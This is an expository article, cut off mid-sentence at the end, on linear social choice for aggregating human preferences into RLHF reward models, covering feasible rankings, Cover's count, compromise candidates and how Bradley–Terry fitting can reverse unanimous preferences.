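# Aggregating Rankings When Voters Are Vectors and Rewards Are Linear

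## What does it mean to represent a voter as a vector?

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. In the usual setup, the candidates are just names on a list. Each voter ranks the names, and a voting rule turns the rankings into a winner or a group ranking. We can't infer a voter's opinion of one candidate from their opinion of another, and if a new candidate is added, everyone has to vote again.

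In linear social choice, each candidate is a point in a vector space whose coordinates are the candidate's measurable features. Each voter is a direction in that space and prefers candidates that lie further in that direction. The group's ranking must also come from a single direction. Ge, Halpern and colleagues coined the name in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They had AI systems in mind, because developers train those systems on large numbers of conflicting human judgments. But the model works for anything described by a list of numbers, such as politicians, patients waiting for a kidney, or charities waiting for food.

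### Three responses and three voters

A *candidate vector* is the list of numbers that describes a candidate. Suppose the candidates are three chatbot responses to the same risky question, each scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. Response A answers in full, including the dangerous details, and gets (3, 1). Response B leaves out the most dangerous details and gets (2, 3). Response C politely refuses and gets (0, 4.5).

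A *voter vector* has one entry per feature, giving the weight that the voter puts on that feature. The voter's *reward* for a candidate measures how much the voter likes it. This reward is the inner product ⟨v, x⟩ of the voter's vector v and the candidate's vector x, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. For example, a voter who weighs both features equally, (1, 1), has a reward of 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5 for response B. Sorting the candidates from highest reward to lowest gives the voter's ranking. Any score of the form r(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, for some fixed vector θ, is a *linear reward*.

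| Voter vector | Reward for A = (3, 1) | Reward for B = (2, 3) | Reward for C = (0, 4.5) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | C, B, A |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | B, C, A |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | A and B tie, then C |

Multiplying a voter vector by ten makes every reward ten times larger but doesn't change the ranking, so (10, 10) and (1, 1) represent the same voter. Because only the vector's direction affects the ranking, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives every voter vector length one. A person who cares intensely and a person who barely cares then have the same vector if their vectors point the same way, but rankings don't contain information about intensity anyway.

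Weights can also be negative. A voter at (−1, 0) wants the least helpful response. That preference is strange, but negative weights are ordinary when the feature is a response's length or a politician's position from left to right.

The tie makes the voter at (2, 1) awkward for the theory, so theorists mostly set such voters aside. A *feasible ranking* is a ranking that some linear reward produces without ties, and Ge and colleagues assume in their 2024 paper that every voter submits one. The *profile* is the collection of all the voters' rankings. Not every ranking is feasible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which three candidates on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, allow only two of the six possible orders.

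The reward is linear in the chosen features and not in the raw attributes of an outcome, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explains. For example, no weight on length alone can represent a voter who likes medium-length responses, but a negative weight on a second feature, the distance from 200 words, can. In AI work the features usually come from an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and most of these numbers have no name like "helpfulness". How well the model can represent a voter therefore depends on whether the features are rich enough.

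### Comparisons as difference vectors

People rarely rank a long list of options. They look at two and pick one. In the linear model such a comparison has a neat form. Subtract A from B and the result is (−1, 2): going from A to B costs one point of helpfulness and gains two points of harmlessness. A voter prefers B exactly when that trade is worth it under their weights. In general, voter v prefers b to a exactly when

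⟨v, b − a⟩ > 0,

because ⟨v, b⟩ > ⟨v, a⟩ is the same inequality with one term moved across. The vector b − a is the *difference vector* of the comparison. For the voter (1, 0) the inner product with (−1, 2) is −1, so this voter keeps A. For (1, 1) it is 1 and for (0, 1) it is 2, so both of them switch to B.

The voters for whom the inner product is exactly zero lie on the line through the origin perpendicular to (−1, 2). This line passes through (2, 1), which explains the tie in the table. Voters on one side of the line prefer A and those on the other prefer B. In this example, the side depends on whether the voter weighs helpfulness more than twice as heavily as harmlessness. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane that still divides the space of voters into two halves. A voter's answer to one comparison therefore places them in one half, and their answer to the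 next divides that half again, unless the first answer already determined the second.

A voter's answers also determine their preferences on some pairs they were never asked about. If a voter prefers B to both A and C, their vector has a positive inner product with B − A = (−1, 2) and with B − C = (2, −1.5), and hence with the sum, (1, 0.5). So they must prefer a response at (3, 3.5) to B, even if they have never seen it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the general rule that a voter who prefers two directions also prefers every combination of them with non-negative weights. Linearity is a strong assumption, but it makes the model useful because a few answers determine the voter's preferences over a whole cone of comparisons.

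The length of the difference vector doesn't affect which option each voter prefers. A trade of (−10, 20) splits the voters the same way as (−1, 2). Length matters only when someone fits a reward to the voters' answers.

### Who the voters can be

In the most obvious case, the voters are people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. The paper describes each outcome by 23 features, such as how many elderly women or dogs would die and whether the victims were crossing legally. It then fits a separate vector of weights to each of 1,303,778 visitors, using 18,254,285 comparisons in total. That is about 14 comparisons per person to estimate 23 weights, so the individual vectors must be rough, as the paper acknowledges.

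*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) uses voter vectors for two smaller groups with more at stake. In one dataset, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with each patient described by eight features. The other dataset comes from a food rescue programme and has 19 voters and seven features. The fitting method models the probability that voter i picks a over b as σ(⟨β, a − b⟩), where β is the voter vector, a − b is the difference vector, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fitted β is the one that makes the voter's actual answers most likely.

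A voter can also be a whole country. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reuses the Moral Machine data and gives each of 137 countries one vector of 24 weights. It first drops countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose fitted model correctly predicted less than half of its training answers.

A voter can be a principle instead of a person. AI developers sometimes write down principles, such as "be helpful", "be honest" and "be harmless", and have a human or a model judge which of two responses better follows each one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so "be harmless" ranks responses by harmlessness alone, just as the voter (0, 1) does. They think the linear model fits principles better than it fits crowds of annotators, based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that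 language models store some high-level concepts as directions in their embeddings. If harmlessness is such a direction, then the principle "be harmless" is a voter vector, more or less by definition. The hypothesis covers only some concepts, though, and they call their use of it a simplifying assumption.

### One reward for many people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for making a language model behave as people want. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks annotators to pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well. A candidate here is a prompt together with a response. The reward model has to score candidates that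 no annotator has seen, so a list of rankings is not enough as the output. In the simplest setup, the reward model is linear, meaning it applies a vector of weights, θ, to a fixed embedding of the text, and fitting it means choosing θ. Real training often adjusts the embedding as well, so the linear model is a simplification of RLHF.

A single reward model fitted to many annotators learns their shared view where they agree. When they disagree, the fitted reward must match some annotators' preferences over others' or fall somewhere in between, and the reward model is then, as Nasipuri and colleagues write, "performing an act of aggregation". The usual statistical approach avoids this by treating disagreement as noise around a shared truth. That may be fair when annotators are judging which of two summaries contains an error, but it's much less fair when one annotator values frankness and another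 values caution.

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia call it a "leap of faith" to pool many people's answers into one model. Their example is an earlier kidney exchange project in which researchers asked online workers to choose between patients, then fitted a single set of scores to all the answers, as if one slightly inconsistent person had given them.

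In RLHF, the pooling is usually hard to undo afterwards. The datasets typically don't record which annotator gave which answer, so the developer may have as little as one bit of information per person (Ge et al., 2026). *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) criticises RLHF research for looking almost exclusively at whether rewards generalise to new text and neglecting how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Developers still decide how to combine those preferences when they choose a loss function.

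A *loss-based rule* works as follows. For each comparison, compute t, the reward of the rejected option minus the reward of the chosen one. A positive t means that the reward disagrees with the voter. Turn t into a penalty ℓ(t), add up the penalties over all voters and all their comparisons, and output the θ with the smallest total. The usual penalty in RLHF is the *Bradley–Terry loss*,

ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t).

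The loss comes from a model of noisy choice, in which a voter picks b over a with probability e^r(b) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). It is minus the logarithm of the probability of the choice the voter made, so the reward with the smallest total loss is the one that makes the observed choices most likely. Suppose a voter chose B over A. The reward θ = (1, 1) gives B one point more than A, so t = r(A) − r(B) = −1 and the loss is 0.31. The reward θ = (1, 0) gives A one point more than B, so t = 1 and the loss is 1.31.

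Suppose the voters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) each compare all three pairs of responses, making nine comparisons. The total Bradley–Terry loss is about 11.5 if the group adopts the first voter's vector as its reward, and about 9.6 if it adopts the second's. Both are worse than giving every response a reward of zero, which gives a loss of 6.2. The minimum loss is about 5.8, at roughly θ = (0.94, 0.94), which gives the group ranking B, C, A.

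The length of θ matters in this calculation, unlike the length of a voter vector. The reward (10, 10) ranks the responses in the same order but has a loss of about 20, because it scores responses far apart even on comparisons where some voters disagree. The length of the difference vectors matters for a similar reason. t is an inner product with the difference vector, so a long difference vector produces a large positive or negative t, and a large positive t means a large loss.

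### Two conditions on the group's ranking

Social choice theorists have no true answer to check a rule against, so they judge it by axioms, which are conditions that any sensible rule should meet. Two of these axioms matter most here.

*Pareto optimality* (PO) requires that if every voter prefers a to b, the group's reward ranks a above b. If we add a fourth response D = (1, 0.5) to the example, which is less helpful and less harmless than A, all three voters prefer A to D, so the group's reward must rank A above D. Under the principles reading, a violation would give the higher reward to a response that is worse by every written principle. Every standard voting method satisfies PO when candidates are just names, but a fitted linear reward can violate it.

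*Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) requires the rule to output a feasible ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In the three-voter example, majorities of two to one prefer B to A, C to A and B to C. The ranking B, C, A matches all three majorities and is feasible because the vector (1, 1) produces it. PMC therefore requires this ranking, and the Bradley–Terry loss does output it. PMC imposes no requirement when the majorities form a cycle, with B beating A, A beating C and C beating B.

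### Where the model came from

Before this approach had a name, the Moral Machine project of 2017 already represented each voter as a vector and used a linear reward on features. Noothigattu and colleagues aggregated the 1.3 million voter vectors by taking their mean, which they then used to make decisions. To test this simple rule, they compared its choices with those of the Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, applied to rankings drawn from the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Both methods relied on the same fitted vectors, so the test could not show whether the vectors were right.

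The 2020 paper introduced the axioms and dropped the features, so each candidate has its own number. Noothigattu and colleagues asked which axioms hold when a researcher fits those numbers to pooled comparisons. A version of PO holds, and the proof is short. If a beats b head to head and does better than b against every other candidate, but b has the higher fitted number, then swapping the two numbers makes the data more likely. The original fit therefore can't have been the best one.

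The Bradley–Terry fit can violate pairwise majority consistency (PMC). In one counterexample, a beats b by 3 comparisons to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority order is a, b, c, but the fit gives a the value 0, b about 0.32 and c about −1.26, so b ranks first because of its lopsided win over c. Among sampled three-candidate datasets with a clear majority order, the Bradley–Terry fit got the order wrong in 16.6%.

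In 2024, Ge and colleagues restored the features and kept the same axioms. They noted that the 2020 counterexamples rely on some pairs getting more comparisons than others (eleven against five, in the case above), and they showed that with linear rewards PMC fails even when every pair gets the same number. The short proof of PO also no longer works. It swaps two candidates' rewards, which is easy when each candidate has its own number, but linear rewards can be adjusted only through θ, and changing θ to fix one pair can shift the rewards of all the other candidates.

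## Which rankings can a linear reward produce?

All the rewards depend on the same θ, so some rankings may be impossible to produce. We can find which ones for the earlier responses A = (3, 1), B = (2, 3) and C = (0, 4.5) by rotating a voter vector anticlockwise around the origin, starting at (1, 0).

The ranking is A, B, C until the vector reaches a line on which two responses tie. A and B tie along (2, 1), at an angle of 27 degrees, and past that line the ranking is B, A, C. At 41 degrees A and C swap, which gives B, C, A, and at 53 degrees B and C swap, which gives C, B, A. The ranking then stays the same for almost half a turn, until the vector reaches the other end of the line on which A and B tie.

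| Angle of the voter vector | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 233° to 360°, and 0° to 27° | A, B, C |
| 27° to 41° | B, A, C |
| 41° to 53° | B, C, A |
| 53° to 207° | C, B, A |
| 207° to 221° | C, A, B |
| 221° to 233° | A, C, B |

All six orders appear, so all are feasible, but some cover a much wider range of angles than others. The order A, B, C and its reverse cover 307 of the 360 degrees, because the three responses lie close to a straight line with B in the middle. B comes last only between 207 and 233 degrees, where both weights are negative and the voter wants unhelpful, harmful responses.

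The voter vectors that produce the same ranking form a *cone*, meaning their sums and positive multiples also produce that ranking. So if two voters agree on the whole ranking, every weighted average of their vectors produces it too.

The same holds with more candidates and more features. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m candidates has its own hyperplane of ties through the origin, and together these hyperplanes cut the space of voter vectors into cones. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, Polytopes, Oriented Matroids, and Allowable Graphs of Permutations*, describe a one-to-one match between the full-dimensional cones and the rankings without ties that a vector can produce, so the number of feasible rankings equals the number of cones.

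### Counting the cones

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out this number while studying pattern classifiers. His illustration is an art judge who scores paintings on d attributes and ranks them by a weighted average. If Q(m, d) is the number of feasible rankings of m candidates with d features, then

Q(m, d) = Q(m − 1, d) + (m − 1) Q(m − 1, d − 1),

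with Q(m, 1) = Q(2, d) = 2. The starting values are easy to check. With a single feature the voter can only want more of it or less of it, and two candidates have only two orders.

The recurrence comes from adding the candidates one at a time. Suppose m − 1 candidates have already cut the space into Q(m − 1, d) cones. A new candidate forms a pair with each old one, which adds m − 1 hyperplanes. Each new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into Q(m − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old cone in two, so each new hyperplane adds Q(m − 1, d − 1) cones.

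This sum relies on the fact that two new hyperplanes cannot cross inside an old cone. Where two new hyperplanes cross, the new candidate ties with two old candidates, so those two also tie with each other. The crossing therefore lies on an old hyperplane, at the edge of the old cones.

Bennett (1956) had given the same recurrence eleven years earlier in *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix*. He was a psychologist who wanted to infer the number of factors behind a group of people's rankings from the rankings themselves.

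With two features, the recurrence gives m(m − 1) rankings. We can also count them directly. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 lines crosses the circle of directions twice, and the crossings divide the circle into m(m − 1) arcs, one for each ranking. Ten candidates therefore allow 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, or one in 40,320. *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers* (Smith, 2014) tabulates the counts for more features.

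| Features | Feasible rankings of ten candidates | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

As the last row illustrates, every ranking is feasible when m is at most d + 1 and the candidates are in general position. For example, Hollender and Kraiczy point out that in the plane, a linear reward can produce any reward differences between three candidates that don't lie on one line. For B's reward to be two points above A's and C's to be five points above A's, θ must satisfy ⟨θ, B − A⟩ = 2 and ⟨θ, C − A⟩ = 5. These two equations in two unknowns have a solution because B − A and C − A are not parallel.

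Most rankings can still be feasible when m is just above d + 1. Five candidates with three features allow 72 of 120 rankings, and the table gives 80% for ten candidates with eight features. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore overstate the limit when they write that most rankings are unavailable once m exceeds d + 1. But the feasible share does fall toward zero as m grows with d fixed, because the number of all rankings grows like m!, much faster than the number of feasible rankings, which grows like m to the power 2(d − 1).

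Cover interprets the share of rankings that are feasible as a coin-toss probability. It equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails when tossing m − 2 coins whose chances of heads are 1/3, 1/4, and so on down to 1/m. Most of these coins nearly always land on tails. With 1,000 candidates, the expected number of tails is about 992 out of 998, so a model would need roughly 990 features for half of all rankings to be feasible.

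Nasipuri and colleagues use an embedding of 768 numbers. If an annotator ranks four responses to one prompt, the embedding will almost certainly allow all 24 orders. But when one θ has to rank thousands of prompt–response pairs at once, nearly all conceivable rankings are infeasible. This restriction isn't necessarily bad, because real preferences are far from random, and a model that allowed every ranking could not predict anything about an unseen response.

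All these counts assume general position, which for Cover means no three candidates on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. This condition isn't quite enough to guarantee the counts. The four corners of a square satisfy it in the plane, but opposite sides are parallel, so their pairs of corners tie for the same reward vectors, and the square allows 8 rankings instead of 12. Padrol and Philippe prove that Cover's number is an upper bound for any set of candidates. Candidates in general position reach it when the lines and planes through separate groups of them are also never parallel. Features scored from 1 to 5 put candidates on a grid with many parallel difference vectors, so these candidates will usually allow fewer rankings than the bound.

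### Testing a single ranking

Nobody needs to list the cones to find out whether one particular ranking is feasible. Let the ranking be c₁, c₂, …, cₘ from best to worst, and look for a vector θ with

⟨θ, cₖ − cₖ₊₁⟩ ≥ 1 for every k from 1 to m − 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even with thousands of inequalities. Ge and colleagues, who describe the test, need only the m − 1 neighbouring pairs. If c₁ beats c₂ and c₂ beats c₃, adding the two inequalities shows that c₁ beats c₃. The 1 on the right rules out ties. If it were 0, θ = 0 would pass for every ranking. Any positive number would work, because scaling θ scales every gap by the same factor.

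The program can also check whether any feasible ranking agrees with every comparison in an incomplete list. Ge and colleagues build an aggregation rule that runs the program repeatedly.

If the program has no solution, a short certificate can also prove that. Subtracting a lower-ranked candidate's vector from a higher-ranked one's gives a difference vector. Nasipuri and colleagues state that a ranking is infeasible exactly when some combination of its difference vectors, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, sums to the zero vector.

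With the three candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the ranking 1, 0, 2 is infeasible. Its neighbouring difference vectors are 1 − 0 = 1 and 0 − 2 = −2. Any θ that produced the ranking would have a positive inner product with both, and therefore with twice the first plus the second. But that sum is zero, so its inner product with θ is zero. Conversely, every infeasible ranking has nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of its difference vectors is zero. This is Gordan's theorem, a classical result about linear inequalities.

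Extra features don't make more rankings possible if the three candidates still lie on one line. Their difference vectors are all parallel, so the three hyperplanes coincide and there are only two cones.

Moving the lower-ranked candidates to the other side of the certificate's equation shows that a weighted mix of candidates equals the mix obtained by replacing each candidate with one ranked below it. A linear reward must give equal mixes equal totals, so it can't give every candidate in the first mix a higher reward than its replacement.

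### The compromise that can't win

The most serious loss concerns candidates in the middle. Add a fourth response M at the mean of A, B and C, which is about (1.67, 2.83). For any θ,

r(M) = (r(A) + r(B) + r(C)) / 3,

because the inner product of θ with an average is the average of the inner products. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. So M never comes first, for any voter or for the group, and it never comes last either. The same is true of any candidate that is a weighted average of others.

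Cover drew this case, a point inside a triangle, next to four points at the corners of a quadrangle. Both arrangements allow 12 of the 24 rankings, because the recurrence gives the same count wherever the candidates are, but the feasible rankings differ. In the quadrangle, any of the four candidates can come first. With a point inside the triangle, the feasible rankings are the 12 that place that point second or third.

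Bennett showed that any d + 2 candidates can be split into two groups such that no linear reward ranks all of either group above all of the other. For the triangle, the groups are M and the three corners. For the quadrangle, each group is the two ends of a diagonal. This split works because the diagonals cross at a point that is a mix of either pair.

In the chatbot example it hardly matters that M can't win, since B is better than M on both features. It matters more when the middle candidate is the one that most people could accept. Suppose two policy axes place an East party at (2, 0), a North party at (−1, 2), a South party at (−1, −2) and a Centre party at (0, 0), the mean of the other three. There are three voters:

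| Voter vector | Ranking |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | East, Centre, North, South |
| (−0.5, 1) | North, Centre, East, South |
| (−0.6, −1) | South, Centre, East, North |

Centre is everyone's second choice and beats each of the other parties by two votes to one. The majorities on all six pairs agree with the ranking Centre, East, North, South. This ranking is not feasible, even though each voter's own ranking is. The certificate is that the difference vectors Centre − East, Centre − North and Centre − South sum to zero with weights of one. PMC therefore does not apply here. Ge and colleagues limited the axiom to feasible rankings because of such cases, and they give their own example.

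How often this happens depends on the features. When m is at most d + 1 and the candidates are in general position, none of them is an average of the others. Also, a response that readers would consider a compromise need not have an embedding that is the average of the other responses' embeddings. The problem is worst with few features and many candidates, as in a two-axis political map.

### Voters with an ideal point

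The linear voter always wants more of something. A voter at (1, 0) prefers East to Centre, and would prefer a party at (50, 0) to both. Many people would rather have a candidate close to a position they like. A voter with an *ideal point* v has utility −‖x − v‖² for candidate x, where ‖x − v‖ is the distance between the two. Whether real voters behave like this is an empirical question, but the mathematics takes one line:

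−‖x − v‖² = 2⟨v, x⟩ − ‖x‖² − ‖v‖².

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The other terms are linear in the enlarged features (x, ‖x‖²), with voter vector (2v, −1). Adding the squared length of the candidate vector as a feature therefore turns every ideal-point voter into a linear voter. Cover closes his paper with this rewriting.

This lets the middle response, M, rank first. The squared lengths of A, B and C are 10, 13 and 20.25, which average about 14.4, while M's is only 10.8, so M is no longer the average of the other three in the enlarged space. A voter whose ideal point is exactly at M has the vector (3.33, 5.67, −1). This voter's rewards are 10.8 for M, 10.7 for B, 5.7 for A and 5.3 for C, so M comes first.

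The group's reward can also use the new feature. In the election, the vector (0, 0.1, −1) gives Centre 0, East −4, North −4.8 and South −5.2. These scores produce the majority ranking, which was infeasible before. The three voters can keep their old rankings by putting zero weight on the new feature.

For the three candidates at 0, 1 and 2, the enlarged vectors are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). These no longer lie on a line, so all six rankings are feasible. The enlarged model is therefore broader than the ideal-point model, which produces only four of the six because a voter who wants a candidate near a given position never ranks the middle candidate last. The other two rankings require a positive weight on the squared length, which means the voter prefers candidates far from some point.

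*Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives the count only for ideal-point voters, a result of Good and Tideman from 1977. These voters rank candidates by distance from an ideal point, so the dividing line between two candidates is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, which needn't pass through the origin. Ten candidates in the plane allow up to 916 such rankings, compared with 90 for linear voters. The 90 are among the 916, and Smith shows that they belong to the unbounded regions, so a linear voter is in effect an ideal-point voter whose ideal point is extremely far away.

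The enlarged linear model has three features, so by Cover's recurrence it allows up to 1,742 rankings of the ten candidates. These are the 916 distance rankings and their 916 reversals, with the 90 linear rankings, which are in both groups, counted once. In general, the number of distance rankings grows like m to the power 2d, which *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) also finds. For linear voters, the exponent is 2d − 2.

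The extra feature ‖x‖² makes no difference when all candidate vectors have the same length, as with embeddings scaled to length one. It is then a constant, so ranking by distance to v is the same as ranking by the inner product with v. Such candidates also lie on a sphere, where no point is an average of other points, so the compromise problem disappears.

Other features can recover still more rankings. Padrol and Philippe describe the general method of adding every product of the original features up to some degree, which makes a polynomial reward in the old features a linear reward in the new ones. But for a 768-number embedding, all products up to degree two make about 296,000 features, and each needs a weight fitted from the same comparisons. Having more feasible rankings also doesn't guarantee a sensible choice among them, since Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Bradley–Terry loss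 can still violate PO with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree.

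## Why can a fitted reward reverse a unanimous preference?

The Centre party could not come first because no linear reward ranks it first. By contrast, at least one linear reward always satisfies PO, because if every voter prefers x to y, each voter's own vector ranks x above y. Ge and colleagues proved that loss-based rules can still choose a linear reward that violates PO.

By their Theorem 3.1, a loss-based rule with linear rewards fails both PO and PMC whenever its loss ℓ(t) meets two conditions:

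- Some value of t gives a lower penalty than t = 0 does.
- The loss is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

A loss is convex if its slope never falls as t grows, and strictly convex if its slope always rises. The Bradley–Terry loss, the exponential loss e^t and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + t) all meet the conditions on the loss. Those conditions exclude losses like max(0, t), for which θ = 0 is already optimal. That reward ties all the candidates, so any ranking would count as a correct output.

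A rule "fails" an axiom here if at least one set of candidates and voters produces a violation. Many datasets produce none.

### A worked reversal

The proof starts with three candidates, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c and one third rank them c, b, a, so the voters don't yet agree unanimously on any pair.

Take one pair, and let g be the reward of the majority's choice minus the reward of the other candidate. The average Bradley–Terry loss is (2/3) log(1 + e^−g) + (1/3) log(1 + e^g). Its slope is σ(g) − 2/3, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so the loss is lowest at g = log 2, or about 0.69. The three pairs can't all have this gap, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best compromise gives a and b the same gap, r, as b and c, and gives a and c a gap of 2r. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

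σ(r) + σ(2r) = 4/3,

so r is about 0.468. The rewards are 0.936 for a, 0.468 for b and 0 for c. The vector that produces them is θ = (r, 0), which ignores the second feature.

Now add a near-copy of each candidate: a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′ = (−ε, δε), where ε and δ are small positive numbers. The majority ranks the six candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups disagree on fourteen of the fifteen pairs, but everyone prefers c′ to c.

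If ε were zero, each copy would coincide with its original. Each of the three old comparisons would then appear four times, and the comparisons between a copy and its original would add the same loss for every θ, so the optimum would still be (0.468, 0). Ge and colleagues show by continuity that a small enough ε moves the optimum only slightly. The reward of c′ is then about −0.468ε and the reward of c is 0, so the fitted reward ranks c above c′. This violates PO. It also violates PMC, because the majority's ranking is feasible and the rule doesn't return it.

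The copies needn't be extremely close. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the voter vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 0) produce the two rankings, and the Bradley–Terry fit is about θ = (0.42, 0.09).

| Candidate | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ = (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b = (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ = (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
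| c′ = (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups give c′ a higher reward than c, and this is the only preference that everyone shares, but the fitted reward puts c′ last. The rule selects this reward because it has the lowest total loss, although the best linear reward that doesn't rank c above c′ has a total loss only 0.3% higher.

More data doesn't prevent the reversal, because extra comparisons bring the fit closer to an optimum that already has the reversal. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, simulated the construction with ε = 0.01, a 60/40 split of voters and noisy answers. The reversal became more common as the number of comparisons per pair grew, and with 2,000 per pair it happened in all thirty runs.

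### A slip in the published proof

Ge and colleagues give the majority the voter vector (1, 1) and choose δ between 0 and 1. But this vector gives c′ a reward of −ε + δε, which is negative, so a voter at (1, 1) would prefer c to c′ and the preference would no longer be unanimous. The paper's footnote reverses the sign, listing the reward as (1 − δ)ε.

Hollender and Kraiczy use the same vector when they retell the construction. Nasipuri and colleagues mention in a footnote that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that a correction exists, but they don't give the correction. The vector (1, t) works for any t above 1/δ. It gives c′ the positive reward (δt − 1)ε and leaves the rest of the majority's ranking unchanged. The table uses (1, 3) for this reason.

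Rawat keeps the vector (1, 1) and sets δ = 2 instead. This works for the Bradley–Terry loss because the three-candidate optimum puts no weight on the second feature, so c′ gets a negative reward for any δ. Other losses may put a positive weight on the second feature, and then a large δ could lift c′ above c. Changing the voter vector avoids this because δ can be as small as the loss requires, so the theorem is correct as stated.

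### How disagreement creates a budget

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the reversal with a one-voter example. The voter vector is (0.5, 1), and the candidates are x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's rewards are 0.5 for x, 0 for y and 0.05 for z, so the ranking is x, z, y.

If θ can have any length, the reward (50, 100) ranks the candidates correctly with gaps of at least 5, so its loss is almost zero. If θ must have length one, the voter's own direction, (0.45, 0.89), still ranks everything correctly, but its total loss is 1.68. The vector (1, 0) wrongly ranks y above z, yet its loss is only 1.34. The vector of length one with the lowest loss is about (0.998, 0.056), and it also ranks y above z.

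A fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference because the difference vectors of the comparisons have different lengths. The difference vector between z and y has length 0.14, so a θ of length one can't produce a reward gap of more than 0.14 between them. Ranking this pair correctly lowers the loss by at most 0.07 compared with leaving it tied. Each of the two comparisons with x has a difference vector of length one or slightly more, and pointing θ along it lowers the loss by about 0.4. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on θ to a finite "budget". Comparisons have more influence on the direction of θ when their difference vectors are long or point in directions that occur often.

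In the six-candidate example, the voters' disagreement limits the length of θ even though there is no explicit limit. On a pair that splits the voters two to one, a wider gap lowers the loss for the majority and raises it for the minority. Beyond a gap of 0.69, the minority's loss grows faster than the majority's falls, so making θ longer eventually raises the total. When the disputed comparisons span all the directions of the space, they limit θ in every direction. Widening the gap between c′ and c would always lower the loss on that comparison, because everyone agrees on it. But their difference vector is so short that widening the gap noticeably would require a much longer θ or a different direction, and either would raise the loss on the fourteen disputed pairs.

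The same dependence on length appears in the training of real reward models. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a single comparison changes the model. For the final linear layer, the size of the change is (1 − σ(g)) times the distance between the two responses' embeddings, where g is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Only the first factor measures how wrong the model is. They also found that, among pairs on which a model was about equally wrong, those with more distant embeddings produced larger changes.

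This matters because some of the closest pairs have the clearest right answers. A correct program and a copy with one logical error are close together in the embedding, although nobody would want the broken one, while a refusal and a harmful answer are far apart. In RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. When they weighted each pair by the inverse of its distance, they reported gains of over 5% on the reasoning category. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that unanimous preferences were reversed, because they measured accuracy rather than violations of PO, and their training also adjusts the embedding.

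### What happens without the linear restriction

A natural explanation is that the linear reward is too rigid. When each candidate can have any reward, as in the 2020 model of Noothigattu and colleagues, PO holds because swapping two misplaced rewards improves the fit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such rewards rank candidates by Borda count if every pair is compared equally often, assuming unlimited data and a small penalty on large rewards.

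The proof is short if we start from an equation in Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Let W(x) be the share of comparisons that candidate x wins, averaged over its opponents. At the optimum, every candidate x satisfies

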